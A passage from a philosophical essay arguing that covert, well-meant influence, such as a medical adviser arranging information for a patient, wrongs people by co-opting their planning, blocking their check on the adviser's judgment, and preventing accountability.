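Tonya can't refuse an influence she doesn't know about. T. M. Scanlon, whom Gorin quotes, argues that people have a strong reason to want to direct their efforts toward aims they have chosen and "not to have one's planning co-opted". This reason does not depend on whether the other person's plan is good. Tonya's reason may be especially strong. If her partner used to control her, she may very much want to stay away from him without anyone else managing her, even at some risk of going back.

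For Dana the loss is small, because she can read the two papers in any order she likes. It would be larger if the adviser had arranged everything she read for a month. If he asked her beforehand, he could avoid the loss without explaining each step. She might say, "I panic about these things, so put it to me in whatever way helps me take it in." Such permission has limits. Parmer points out that letting someone into your house doesn't permit them to destroy your property. Similarly, letting an adviser choose the order of the papers doesn't permit him to withhold the figures.

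Concealment also prevents Dana from checking the adviser's judgment. Sunstein's central objection to manipulation rests partly on a version of John Stuart Mill's harm principle. He argues that people know what is in their own interests and should have a chance to decide without manipulation, which might lead them to promote the manipulator's welfare instead. A well-meaning influencer can also be wrong about someone's interests. Suppose Dana has recently decided to put the operation off so that she will be well enough to travel to her daughter's wedding next month. If the adviser says, "I think that story is making you overrate the risk", she can tell him that her main concern is now the wedding. If he says nothing, she has no particular reason to mention it.

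People who correct others covertly can easily mistake a disagreement for an error. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe various sales practices as manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire suggests that they see manipulation because consumers make choices the two economists consider irrational, and that this shows contempt for the decisions of poorer people. Her warning also applies to medical advisers, who may know far more than their patients about an operation but less about what it would mean for the patients' lives.

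Sunstein's premise is weakest where covert correction is most tempting, because a severely depressed patient may not be able to judge what is good for her. But when the patient can't provide her usual check on the doctor's judgment, the doctor has more reason to look for another, such as consulting a colleague or someone who knew what the patient wanted before the illness.

The remaining problem is that Dana can't hold the adviser to account. Parmer quotes Gibert asking whether the target is owed an apology, and whether the target could reasonably demand that the influencer stop. In one of her examples, a chess player picks her teeth to distract her opponent. He can at least see what she is doing and object. Dana could have a good complaint against her adviser and never make it, because she doesn't know there is anything to complain about. If the operation goes badly, she may also blame herself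 for a decision that he helped shape.

He can repair some of this by telling her later. She could then criticize him, ask for an apology or choose another adviser, and the depressed patient could do the same after recovering. But if he tells her after the operation, it is too late for her to refuse his influence or correct a misunderstanding about what she wanted.

Accountability matters more when an institution uses the same influence on many people. Benn and Lazar argue that objections to automated influence on grounds of privacy, exploitation and manipulation are stronger against the structure as a whole than against individual interactions. Something similar may be true of a hospital that trains all its staff to arrange information in a particular way. Each patient might lose very little, but the hospital would be shaping thousands of decisions, and patients who didn't know about the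 policy couldn't challenge it.

Secrecy may be less objectionable between friends. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan thinks autonomy is not as central a concern in small-scale personal relationships, though it still limits what people may do in them. She also suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship. Dana might be touched to learn that her husband had hidden the newspaper, but object if a hospital administrator had done the same. She expects her husband to protect her from some things without asking, whereas the administrator's job is to make sure she can decide for herself.
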